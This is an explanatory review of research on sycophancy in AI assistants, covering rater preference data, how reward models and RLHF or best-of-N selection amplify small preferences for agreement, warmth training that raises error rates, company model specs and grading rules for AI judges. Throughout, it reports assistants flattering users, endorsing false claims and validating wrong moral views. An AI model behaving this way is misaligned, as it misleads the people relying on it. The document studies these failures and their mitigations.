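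Crowdworkers also compared the explained corrections with the deceptive paragraphs, five workers to each pair, for 1,330 judgments in total. They tended to prefer the correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Workers saw the prompt and both answers and said which answer was better. They were given minimal instructions and were not allowed to look anything up.

These workers did not necessarily hold the beliefs, so when they chose the falsehood they were probably fooled rather than flattered. Someone who doesn't know that the sun looks white from space can't easily see what is wrong with a fluent paragraph about its yellow light. Reference books or expert raters would reduce such errors, but they wouldn't solve the problem of raters who know the facts and still like to see the user reassured. A user who held the belief might choose the falsehood more often, but this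 experiment could not show that. Some of the hardest items are also arguable, such as the claim that the keto diet is safe and effective for weight loss. Sharma and colleagues call the dataset a proof of concept.

### When agreement was warranted

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Meta, took up the question that the regression had left open. They drew up to 50,000 examples from each of the three datasets and kept the conversations in which the user made at least one claim, 41,783 in all. An AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, judged how well each claim stood up. It also scored how agreeable each answer was, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. The main measure was then

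margin = share of comparisons where the preferred answer is more agreeable − share where it is less agreeable

Suppose raters compare ten pairs of answers. They prefer the more agreeable answer in four pairs and the less agreeable one in three, and in the other three pairs the answers are equally agreeable. The margin is 40% − 30%, or +10 points. The margin would be about zero if raters ignored how agreeable an answer was and anything correlated with that.

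| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Margin (points) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Number of comparisons | 18,060 | 12,759 | 32,891 |

(Community Alignment has more comparisons than conversations because the researchers paired each chosen answer with each of the others on offer.)

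Ties are so common in Community Alignment that they alone could reduce its margin, but they don't fully explain the difference between the datasets. With ties excluded, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Even in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, it lost about four times in ten.

The picture changes again once the comparisons are split by what the user had claimed. These are some of the margins, in points:

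| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |

Raters in all three datasets favoured agreement with valid claims, which a good assistant should offer. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where agreement does most to mislead, Chatbot Arena has its largest margin in the table, while Community Alignment has a slightly negative one (−2.3). That negative margin is weak evidence, because the researchers report any group with more than 100 comparisons, and near that size a margin has a standard error of five to eight points. The gap of more than 25 points between the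 two datasets is harder to attribute to chance.

In Chatbot Arena, the margin also depended on how users presented their claims. It was +21.8 points when the user made a valid claim and seemed closed to criticism, +13.4 when the claim was valid and the user seemed to welcome criticism, and −3.5 when the user was wrong but open to correction. As the potential harm from wrongly agreeing went from low to high, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. This difference between the datasets is roughly what we would expect if people want reassurance most when the problem is their own, and it fits the preference for sycophantic answers that Cheng and co-workers found in experiments. But the datasets contain different conversations as well as different raters, so this explanation remains a guess.

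Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that the preferred answer was only slightly more likely than the rejected one to contain inappropriate agreement, by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. It was less likely to challenge the user wrongly, by 2.5, 4.1 and 0.7 points respectively. So part of the apparent preference for agreement is a reasonable dislike of assistants that contradict people who are right.

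A reward model isn't given labels for which users were right. If raters mostly reward agreement with valid claims, the model may learn to score agreement highly in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it by training a model on the data.

Their grader is another source of doubt. When they repeated the analysis of HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena with two other AI graders, any two of the three gave the same verdict (that one answer was more agreeable, or that the two tied) on only 54% to 61% of pairs of answers. Still, all three graders found a positive margin in every dataset, and the smallest margin in Community Alignment.

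Smitha Milli, Yasha Sheynin and Maximilian Nickel worked on both the study and Community Alignment, the dataset that comes out best. This overlap is a reason to check the less flattering figures in the appendix, though it doesn't make the result wrong. American raters in that dataset favoured agreement with invalid factual claims by a margin of +10.1, from 375 comparisons, but disfavoured agreement with contested claims that users made about themselves, with a margin of −14.2. An average close to zero can hide opposite preferences like these.

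### Validation in answers to requests for advice

Researchers at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, none of which sells an assistant, reached a similar result for social sycophancy. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, a later version of their study of social sycophancy, compared preferred and rejected answers on three measures. They used 1,445 requests for advice from three preference datasets and 10,000 random pairs from HH-RLHF. (One of the three, UltraFeedback, records an AI model's judgments rather than people's.)

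| Share of answers that... | Advice, preferred | Advice, rejected | HH-RLHF, preferred | HH-RLHF, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| validate the user's feelings | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| avoid giving direct guidance | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| accept the user's framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences in validation and indirectness are statistically significant, but those in framing are not. Cheng and colleagues correctly conclude that preference datasets reward social sycophancy, though the reward is small. It is also odd to count indirectness as flattery in every case, since an answer that lays out options may suit someone who hasn't given enough detail for firm advice.

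A third of the rejected answers to people seeking advice validated the user's feelings, compared with 22% of human advisers' answers in the main part of the study. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but it suggests that the models whose answers went to the raters already offered more validation than people do. If so, raters were choosing between two fairly validating answers. The assistants that Cheng and colleagues tested validated users 72% of the time. The five-point gap between preferred and rejected answers could explain that rate only if training greatly magnified the gap, but when Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against Claude 2's reward model, some forms of sycophancy increased while others decreased.

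### How reliable the raters are

All these margins come from raters' choices, which often aren't settled preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The researchers then tested their models only on pairs where a rater had called one answer "much better", because the "slightly better" judgments were too inconsistent.

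If every judgment were equally likely to be a slip, 68% agreement would mean that about one in five judgments was a slip. Random slips at that rate would shrink a true margin of +15 points to an observed +9. The margins in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena could therefore understate how much raters like agreement, although data from ten people judging other material is weak evidence for any correction.

Inconsistency can also bias the results. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer such questions without holding a real opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever cues are available. In two datasets used for RLHF, they found that the inconsistency was systematic. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than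 13 points on a 100-point scale. A developer's rule for excluding raters can therefore change what the data reward, although these ratings concerned harm and don't show that inconsistent raters favour flattery.

The state that raters are in may matter as well. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who work under sustained stress may come to prefer different answers, and they give a simple account of how this would reach the reward model:

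overall share preferring A = sum over states of (share of judgments in that state × share preferring A in that state)

Suppose rested raters prefer a frank answer to a soothing one 60% of the time, and strained raters 45% of the time. If strained raters make a fifth of the judgments, the frank answer wins 57% of comparisons. If they make four-fifths, it wins 48%, and the reward model learns that the soothing answer is better. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would only give a more precise estimate of the 48%. Checking whether raters agree with one another would not help much either, because the preferences of people who share a workload and a deadline may shift in the same direction.

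Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have a plan for testing this hypothesis but have not yet measured the effect. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content, and that less is known about people who rank ordinary answers. Some workers may do both jobs.

### What raters are asked to judge

Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute part of the contrast between datasets to how each was collected. They suggest that a visitor to Chatbot Arena may simply vote for the answer they like, while a rater for Community Alignment may think more about values. For the airport question, we would want raters to judge whether the answer would serve the man well, which is not quite what either group is doing. The same rater could easily pick different winners when asked "Which answer would you rather receive?" and "Which answer gives a fair account of what he did?"

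The three datasets can't establish how large that effect is, because they differ in their raters, conversations and answering models as well as their instructions. A proper test would give the same pairs of answers to similar raters under different instructions, and separately vary whether the raters could check facts. Until someone runs that test, the effect of instructions is a plausible but unmeasured explanation for the contrast.

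Written instructions also have limits. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) had an AI rater, Google's Gemma, choose between answers guided by Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The researchers then fitted a reward model to those choices that assigns a separate weight to each behaviour on a list, much like the regression by Sharma and colleagues. Sycophancy still received a positive weight. Human raters might follow such guidance better or worse than Gemma did. Either way, the developer can inspect the weights and override them. The researchers did this in a second version, which prevented undesirable behaviours from receiving a positive weight.

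People favour agreement in most of the data, but usually by a small margin, and often because the user was right, so this evidence doesn't show that people simply prefer flattery. The strongest evidence that they do, Chatbot Arena's +23.4 on invalid moral claims, comes from people who voted on replies to their own messages and weren't asked to judge accuracy. A company that trains on such votes chooses to treat them as a measure of quality. Developers also decide who rates the answers, what they ask the raters, whether the raters may look things up, and which judgments to discard before training.

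## How training magnifies a small preference for agreement

Training can magnify raters' preferences. If raters prefer agreement by a few percentage points, the trained assistant may agree with users far more often than it did before. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens and how large the effect should be. They trace agreement with a false claim, such as "I think it's Greenland", through two steps, first when raters' choices become scores and then when those scores change the model's answers.

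### From choices to scores

Developers usually fit a reward model with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first:

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are the two answers, r is the score (the reward), and σ(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵗ), as in the regression by Sharma and colleagues. Fitting means searching for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. With unlimited data, and if the choices really follow the formula, the search ends at

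r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = ln(P ÷ (1 − P))

where P is the probability that a rater prefers y. An even split gives a difference of zero. If 55 raters in 100 prefer the answer that agrees with the user, its reward is higher by ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.20. That split is invented, but it is milder than the 59% of untied comparisons that the more agreeable answer won in two of the datasets Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined (where many of the users were right).

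Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average reward. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons, but their average reward is 0.09 lower because the one large loss outweighs the nine narrow wins.

Raters' choices may also fail to fit the formula. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which raters are biased towards agreement but the fitted rewards favour correction. They prove that this cannot happen if the bias is large enough compared with the model's errors, so a small bias is covered only when the errors are also small. If every win rate lies between 10% and 90%, a bias of 0.20 is certain to make the fitted rewards favour agreement only when the fitted win rates are off by less than 1.8 percentage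 points on average.

### From scores to answers

If training maximised reward alone, the model could drift into strange text that happens to score well. Engineers therefore usually subtract a charge for moving away from the starting model, and maximise

average reward − (1 ÷ β) × divergence from the starting model

The starting model is the one that enters this round of training, usually after SFT. The divergence (in full, the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model's probabilities for its answers have moved from the old ones. β is the optimisation pressure, and the larger it is, the less the charge matters. The best possible solution is

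π_β(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(βr(x, y)) ÷ Z

where π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model answers prompt x with y, π_β(y | x) is the probability after training, and exp(βr) is e to the power βr. Z is the average of exp(βr) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. On this account, training invents no new answers. It makes some of the answers that the model already gives more common and others rarer.

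Let A be 1 for an answer that endorses the user's false claim and 0 for any other answer. The change in the rate of agreement is then

P_β(A = 1) − P₀(A = 1) = Cov(A, exp(βr)) ÷ Z

where P₀ and P_β are probabilities before and after training. Cov is the covariance across the starting model's answers, which is positive if agreeing answers tend to have an above-average exp(βr). Since Z is always positive, sycophancy on a prompt rises exactly when agreement and the exponentiated reward are positively correlated among the starting model's answers. The right-hand side can also be written as

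p₁p₀(m₁ − m₀) ÷ Z

where p₁ and p₀ are the shares of agreeing and other answers before training, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(βr) within those two groups.

Suppose the starting model goes along with the Greenland claim 20% of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that every agreeing answer gets the same reward and every correcting answer gets a reward 0.20 lower. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.20β), or (55 ÷ 45) to the power β, so β = 10 in effect applies the raters' slight preference ten times. At β = 5, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.68, and the rate of agreement rises from 20% to 41%. At β = 10, the rate reaches 65%.

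| Optimisation pressure | Agreement, starting from 20% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 23% | 1.2% |
| β = 5 | 41% | 2.7% |
| β = 10 | 65% | 7% |
| β = 20 | 93% | 36% |

The right-hand column shows why moderate pressure barely affects a model that is sure of its answer. If the model almost never agrees with the false claim, training has few agreeing answers to make more common, and p₁p₀ is close to zero. The odds still grow by the same factor in both columns, so enough pressure overcomes even a firm answer, and Shapira and colleagues overstate the effect when they write that it effectively eliminates the amplification. The model also has to stay sure after reading what the user wrote. Yao and colleagues found that finished models often gave up firmly held answers after a bare objection, and such a model starts much nearer the middle column.

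The results are the same without the assumption of equal rewards within each group, as long as rewards vary in the same way in both groups and agreeing answers score 0.20 higher throughout. A few outliers in one group can change the results. Suppose every correction has a reward of 1, while 95% of agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and the other 5% are extremely persuasive and have a reward of 3. Agreeing answers have a much lower average reward, and at β = 1 training reduces agreement from 20% to 15%. At β = 2, the outliers raise it from 20% to 42%. A developer who tested only at low β would wrongly expect agreement to fall at β = 2 as well.

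It is hard to say how large β is in practice, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with a penalty equivalent to β = 50 in *Reward Bias Substitution*, though for only 600 steps. Real training can stop well short of the ideal solution, but it can also exaggerate small gaps between scores. One variant of reinforcement learning divides by the standard deviation of a group's scores. In the worked example, it would give the agreeing answers an advantage of +2 and the correcting ones −0.5, whether the gap between them was 0.20 or 0.002.

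Developers can also apply pressure without any further training, by generating N answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. This is called best-of-N selection, and N takes over the role of β:

change in agreement = N × Cov(A, Uᴺ⁻¹)

where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the given one. Only the order of the scores counts. In the worked example, best-of-N would pick an agreeing answer whenever there was at least one to pick, which is 59% of the time with four answers and 97% with sixteen. Real scores overlap, so the effect is usually weaker.

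### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often agreement earns the higher reward, using factual questions that Sharma and colleagues had compiled. In some, the user adds a hesitant guess, for instance that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In others, the user objects to the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, the researchers had a model write 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to put accuracy first. They scored all 128 with public reward models that other developers had trained on human comparisons.

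Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was slightly larger when the user objected than when the user offered a guess. It was similar for all three reward models, even though they ranged from 0.4 billion to about 7 billion parameters. Corrections scored higher on the remaining prompts, where the theory predicts that training will usually make a model less sycophantic.

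The researchers checked this prediction with best-of-N selection, using answers from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. The method partly guarantees this result, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the winning answers. But the result does show that a gap measured on staged answers carries over to answers that another model gives without being told which side to take. A public model that had gone through reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version before it, but that comparison can't show that the reward gap was the cause.

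The 30 to 40% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. The two instructions produced answers that differed in style as well as agreement, and a reward model may favour an encouraging tone or less hedging rather than agreement itself. Some prompts are also poor tests, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. In another listed type of prompt, the user suggests the correct answer, so agreement should score higher. Any prompts of that type in the count would inflate the figure.

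*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test. It used only questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user expressed no view, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. Five public reward models scored the suggested wrong answer above the correct one on 24% to 63% of these questions. The rate was 31% for the model that led a standard ranking of reward models at the time. A developer who relied on that ranking could easily miss the problem, but could find it by running this test before starting reinforcement learning.

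### Mixed results with Claude 2

Three years earlier, Sharma and colleagues had applied the same kinds of pressure with Anthropic's own reward model for Claude 2, which the company had trained on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. The researchers tracked three behaviours: giving kinder feedback on an argument when the user likes it, shifting a factual answer towards the user's belief, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

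"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" first tested best-of-N selection, in which a reward model picked the best of up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. This made the model less likely to change its answers to match a user's beliefs or to repeat a user's mistakes about who wrote a poem, but it did not reduce biased feedback. The paper then measured the same behaviours during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, which used the same reward model. Biased feedback became more common, and so did repeated mistakes about poems, which best-of-N selection had reduced.

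The theory by Shapira and colleagues allows for this, since the direction of the change depends on the reward, the starting model's answers and the prompts, and the two experiments differed in the last two. But the theory is compatible with either outcome, so seeing both gives it little support. Testing it here would have required measuring the reward gaps first and predicting which behaviours would rise.

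Sharma and colleagues also tested the same reward model after changing only its input. Before each conversation, they added a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees to give them. Best-of-N selection with this addition consistently produced less sycophantic answers than selection with the unmodified reward model. The reward model could evidently distinguish more sycophantic answers from less sycophantic ones, but its ordinary scores gave the difference too little weight.

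The researchers also told a model to be sycophantic and had it write 4,096 answers about each misconception they had collected. For the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model gave its highest score to a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always chose a truthful answer when there was one would have chosen a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model scored a sycophantic answer highest even though a truthful one was available.

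Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning started. Sharma and colleagues point out that a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have removed it during training, but it remained.

### A penalty that cancels the effect

If agreement with false claims earns too much reward, an obvious remedy is to subtract some. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement on a given prompt:

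corrected reward = r − λA, with λ = max(0, (1 ÷ β) × ln(m₁ ÷ m₀))

In the worked example, m₁ ÷ m₀ is exp(0.20β), so λ is 0.20 at any pressure. The penalty equals the reward gap, which keeps agreement at the original 20% but doesn't lower it. If training would reduce agreement without a penalty, λ is zero. The correction gives the model closest to the one ordinary training would have produced, among all models that agree no more often than the starting model, so it preserves as much as possible of what else the model learned from the raters.

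Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tested a similar one in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a small classifier to recognise sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activations, and subtracted its score from the reward. They then had a model comment on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and selected the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers. As the number of answers to choose from grew, the user's opinion affected the selected comments more under the ordinary reward and less under the corrected one.

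*From Constitutions to Control* trained three models on the answers that scored highest under a reward that lists each behaviour separately. A heavier penalty on sycophancy made the models' ratings of a text depend less on whether the user liked it, even for kinds of text not in the training data. Some dependence remained, partly because the AI grader's sycophancy scores were imprecise.

The formula also requires a detector that reliably recognises when an answer endorses a false claim, which is hard to build. Users often imply their views without stating them, and a neutral answer can be hard to tell from a soft endorsement. Strong optimisation will also produce answers that agree with the user in ways the detector misses. The penalty should apply only where the user is wrong, so the developer has to know whether the user is wrong in each training prompt. Fein and colleagues tried to remove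 the bias towards agreement from reward models by deleting a single direction in the models' activations, but they could not reduce agreement with wrong users without losing some agreement with users who were right or making the models worse in some other way.

Penalising one flaw can also make others worse. Lamparth and colleagues penalised a small model for long answers during reinforcement learning. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open trivia questions dropped from 56% to 41%. They have not shown the same for a penalty on agreement, but they did find that answers siding with people whom a forum had judged to be at fault were about 125 characters shorter than other answers. A penalty on either length or agreement may therefore affect the other. They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set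 of test answers, however detailed, can show whether a correction removed a flaw or shifted it to another trait. To find out, a developer has to check several traits at once in what the model writes after training.

### When the person who wrote the prompt is the rater

Raters might prefer answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's belief. Shapira and colleagues reason that the second motive should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person is certain to hold whatever view the prompt expresses. They conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic reward models and assistants than ratings by independent raters.

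Nobody has tested this directly. People on Chatbot Arena vote on replies to their own messages, and the large margin there for agreement with invalid moral claims fits the conjecture. But that dataset differs from the others in too many ways to settle it. A direct test would show the same pairs of answers to the person who wrote each prompt and to someone else.

If the conjecture is right, the choice of raters affects the trained model more than the difference in their votes suggests. Suppose people rating answers to their own prompts prefer agreement 60 to 40, and independent raters prefer it 52 to 48 (invented figures). If the model starts out agreeing 20% of the time, training at β = 5 would raise that to 65% with the prompt writers' ratings and 27% with the independent raters'. Thumbs-up clicks in a chatbot nearly always come from the person who wrote the prompt.

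Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for replacing human ratings with written rules or judgments by other models. But the mathematics applies to any judge with a slight preference for agreement, so it gives no reason to expect that this will be enough. Gemma's choices rewarded sycophancy even under a constitution that discourages it, although the choices of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS penalised it.

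### Foreseeable without being intended

In the worked example, raters lean slightly towards agreement, and engineers train the assistant to give answers that raters like. Training magnifies that slight preference, and the assistant ends up endorsing a false claim 65% of the time. This sycophancy is emergent, because nobody involved wants that result.

Developers can also predict this effect before reinforcement learning begins by estimating the reward gap from a set of prompts with false claims and a hundred or so answers to each. Research on the effect predates the 2026 theory. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues tracked sycophancy through a commercial model's training, and in 2024 Papadatos and Freedman showed that it rose as selection became stronger. From then on, companies that trained on human preferences had good reason to run this kind of test on both the reward model and the finished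 assistant before release.

The raters can do little to prevent the effect. Each sees a few answers at a time and doesn't know how the others voted or how hard the developer will optimise. The developer sets β, and in the worked example, raising it from 5 to 10 increases agreement from 41% to 65% with no change in the raters' preferences.

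## What developers chose: warmth, grading rules and memory

Companies publish some of what they want from their assistants, so their own documents are one place to look for deliberate flattery. OpenAI published its first Model Spec in May 2024, according to *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such documents. The list of default behaviours in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* doesn't mention sycophancy, although it includes "Don't try to change anyone's mind". OpenAI published an expanded version of the spec in February 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode* quoted a new instruction from that version, that the assistant should behave like a "firm sounding board" and not like "a sponge that doles out praise".

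OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version of 27 October 2025, keeps the same wording under the heading "Don't be sycophantic". The facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. If the user adds an opinion, the assistant may ask about it or sympathise, but should not change its position solely to agree. In one example, a user asks for comments on a haiku about eating McDonald's in a hotel room, and praising it without mentioning that it breaks the 5-7-5 syllable pattern counts as a violation. OpenAI also rules out white lies. If someone who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will forgive it, the assistant should not say that she surely will. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company revised the Spec again in August 2026, partly to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

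Anthropic has similar rules. In passages that wphillipmoore (2026) quotes, the company tells Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic" and describes deliberately vague answers that placate people as a breach of honesty. It also tells Claude to avoid sycophancy and not to encourage excessive engagement or reliance. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that it plays a crucial role in training. OpenAI writes its Spec mainly for people and calls it "an interface, not an implementation" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

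These rules discourage agreement as an aim in itself, but they leave some room for flattery as a way to bring people back. OpenAI commits to optimising answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Anthropic's rule against fostering engagement applies where the engagement "isn't in the person's genuine interest". Both companies therefore still decide which engagement is good for people. A team that sincerely believed daily visits benefited its users could try to increase them without breaking either rule.

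### How much authority the rules have

OpenAI gives each instruction in the Spec one of five levels of authority. Nobody can override a "root" rule. The rule against sycophancy is at the "user" level, so a user, or a business that builds a product on OpenAI's models, can switch it off with an explicit instruction, but a hint or a friendly tone is not enough. "Be warm" ranks below that rule in the Spec. It is a guideline, the lowest level, so context can override it.

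Training may not preserve that order. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully follow the Spec and that training can inadvertently teach them to act against it. It says it treats this as a serious bug. *SpecEval* gives the GPT-4o update of April 2025 as an example of the gap between the rules and the model's behavior.

Anthropic used an automatic classifier to check for sycophancy in 37,657 conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, and sorted the conversations by topic. The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to results quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The figure for relationships matters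 more in practice, because relationships are among the four topics that made up over three-quarters of the conversations.

### Training a model to be warm

OpenAI was aware that warmth can turn into taking the user's side. The "Be warm" section of the Spec includes an example in which a teenager complains about being grounded for coming home 15 minutes late. In the good answer, the assistant sympathises without undermining the parents, while in the bad one it calls them dramatic and suggests sneaking out of the window.

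Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether training a model to be warmer also makes it less accurate and more sycophantic. They took 3,667 ChatGPT answers from 1,617 conversations that people had donated to a public collection. They had GPT-4o rewrite each answer in a warmer style, with instructions not to change its meaning or factual accuracy. They then ran supervised fine-tuning on the rewritten answers with four open models and GPT-4o. Human raters confirmed that the trained models seemed warmer.

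Both versions of each model then answered questions on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by these amounts:

| Task | Rise in errors (points) |
|---|---|
| Medical questions | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

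Error rates rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points once the researchers controlled for differences between tasks and models. The range of 10 to 30 points in their abstract can only describe particular models and conditions, so 7.43 is the better figure to remember. That is still a large increase for a change that was supposed to affect only style. Relative to each task's starting error rate, errors rose by 60% on average.

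The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad, and narrowed to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. To measure the model's deference, the researchers added a wrong belief to the question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Warm models then made 11 points more errors than the originals, compared with 6.8 points more on plain questions without beliefs or emotions. The wrong belief therefore accounts for only about four of the 11 points. The rest is a loss of accuracy that occurs even when the user has stated no belief, so "sycophancy" doesn't describe it well.

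Several checks suggest that the training procedure itself did not cause the extra errors. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did. They also did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Their answers were shorter, but allowing for length only reduced the average effect to 6.99 points. Most importantly, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct and emotionally neutral. These cold models' error rates rose by at most 3 points and in some conditions fell by as much as 13.

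The comparison between warm and cold versions is less clean for GPT-4o than for the open models. OpenAI's training service gives outsiders little control, and the researchers had to set the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model) two and a half times as high for the warm version as for the cold one. They used identical settings for the warm and cold versions of the open models, and the contrast appears there too.

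A more serious difficulty is what "warm" meant in the experiment. The researchers trained for empathy, informal wording, inclusive pronouns and validating language, so a critic could say that they trained models to validate people and then found that they did. This objection has some force for emotional validation, but much less for factual errors such as calling London the capital of France, because the rewritten answers were supposed to keep their facts. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people tend to use warm phrases when they are also trying not to contradict someone, so a model trained on the phrases learns the avoidance too. They leave open whether training on examples of kind disagreement would produce a model that is both warm and accurate. It is also unclear whether the "frank" friendliness that OpenAI's Spec asks for would do less damage than the friendliness in this experiment.

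Prompting a model to be warm had similar effects to training it to be warm, but they were smaller and less consistent. A company can therefore introduce the problem without retraining the model.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* appeared as a preprint in July 2025 and tested cold training on two models. *Nature* published a version in April 2026 that added GPT-4o to that test. The main result hardly changed, but the claims became more cautious, and "makes" in the title became "can".

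This training used no human ratings. A few thousand rewritten answers were enough to produce the errors, which fits the earlier finding that supervised fine-tuning can raise sycophancy before any preference training. For a company that trains its assistant to be warm, the experiment supports calling the errors "designed" in the side-effect sense, but it isn't evidence that anyone wanted them.

### Grading rules for AI judges

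When an AI model does the scoring in reinforcement learning, someone has to tell it what to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked what happens if the instruction names a pleasant quality, such as supportiveness, empathy or social harmony.

The researchers began with about 3,600 values previously identified in real conversations between people and AI. One AI model rated how likely each value was to encourage sycophancy if a judge gave it too much weight. The researchers then tested 200 of the likelier candidates to see which answers a judge devoted to each value would prefer. They picked 20 of the strongest 50 that did not overlap too much. Another model, Claude Opus, wrote a grading rule for each of the 20 from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy.

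Some of the rules still favoured agreeing with the user. The supportiveness rule penalised answers that "challenge the user's position", and the social harmony rule rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers also paired each value's rule with one that played the value down and rewarded its opposite, for example by favouring honest criticism over encouragement.

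They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, separately under each of the 40 rules. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the judge scored them from 1 to 5. After 1,000 steps, models trained under the rules that stressed a value agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, and those trained under the paired rules 36.93% of the time. The gap of 2.95 points is small, but it was positive for all 20 pairs, and it was still growing when training stopped:

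| Training step | Gap (points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

Part of the gap comes from the paired rules, many of which explicitly required the judge to penalise flattery. A model trained under a neutral rule agreed inappropriately 37.89% of the time. Compared with that, stressing a pleasant value added about 2 points and stressing its opposite removed about 1. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 5.98 points. The gap for "user compliance", whose rule required the judge to reward answers that never push back, was 3.73 points. Stressing mentorship led to slightly less inappropriate agreement than the neutral rule did.

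The researchers had chosen these values because they expected them to cause sycophancy, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary grading rules do. When they repeated it with 20 values drawn at random, stressing some values, such as "self-expression", increased inappropriate agreement, while stressing others, such as "clinical precision", reduced it. The effect depends on what a rule rewards in practice, and a value's name is only a rough guide to that.

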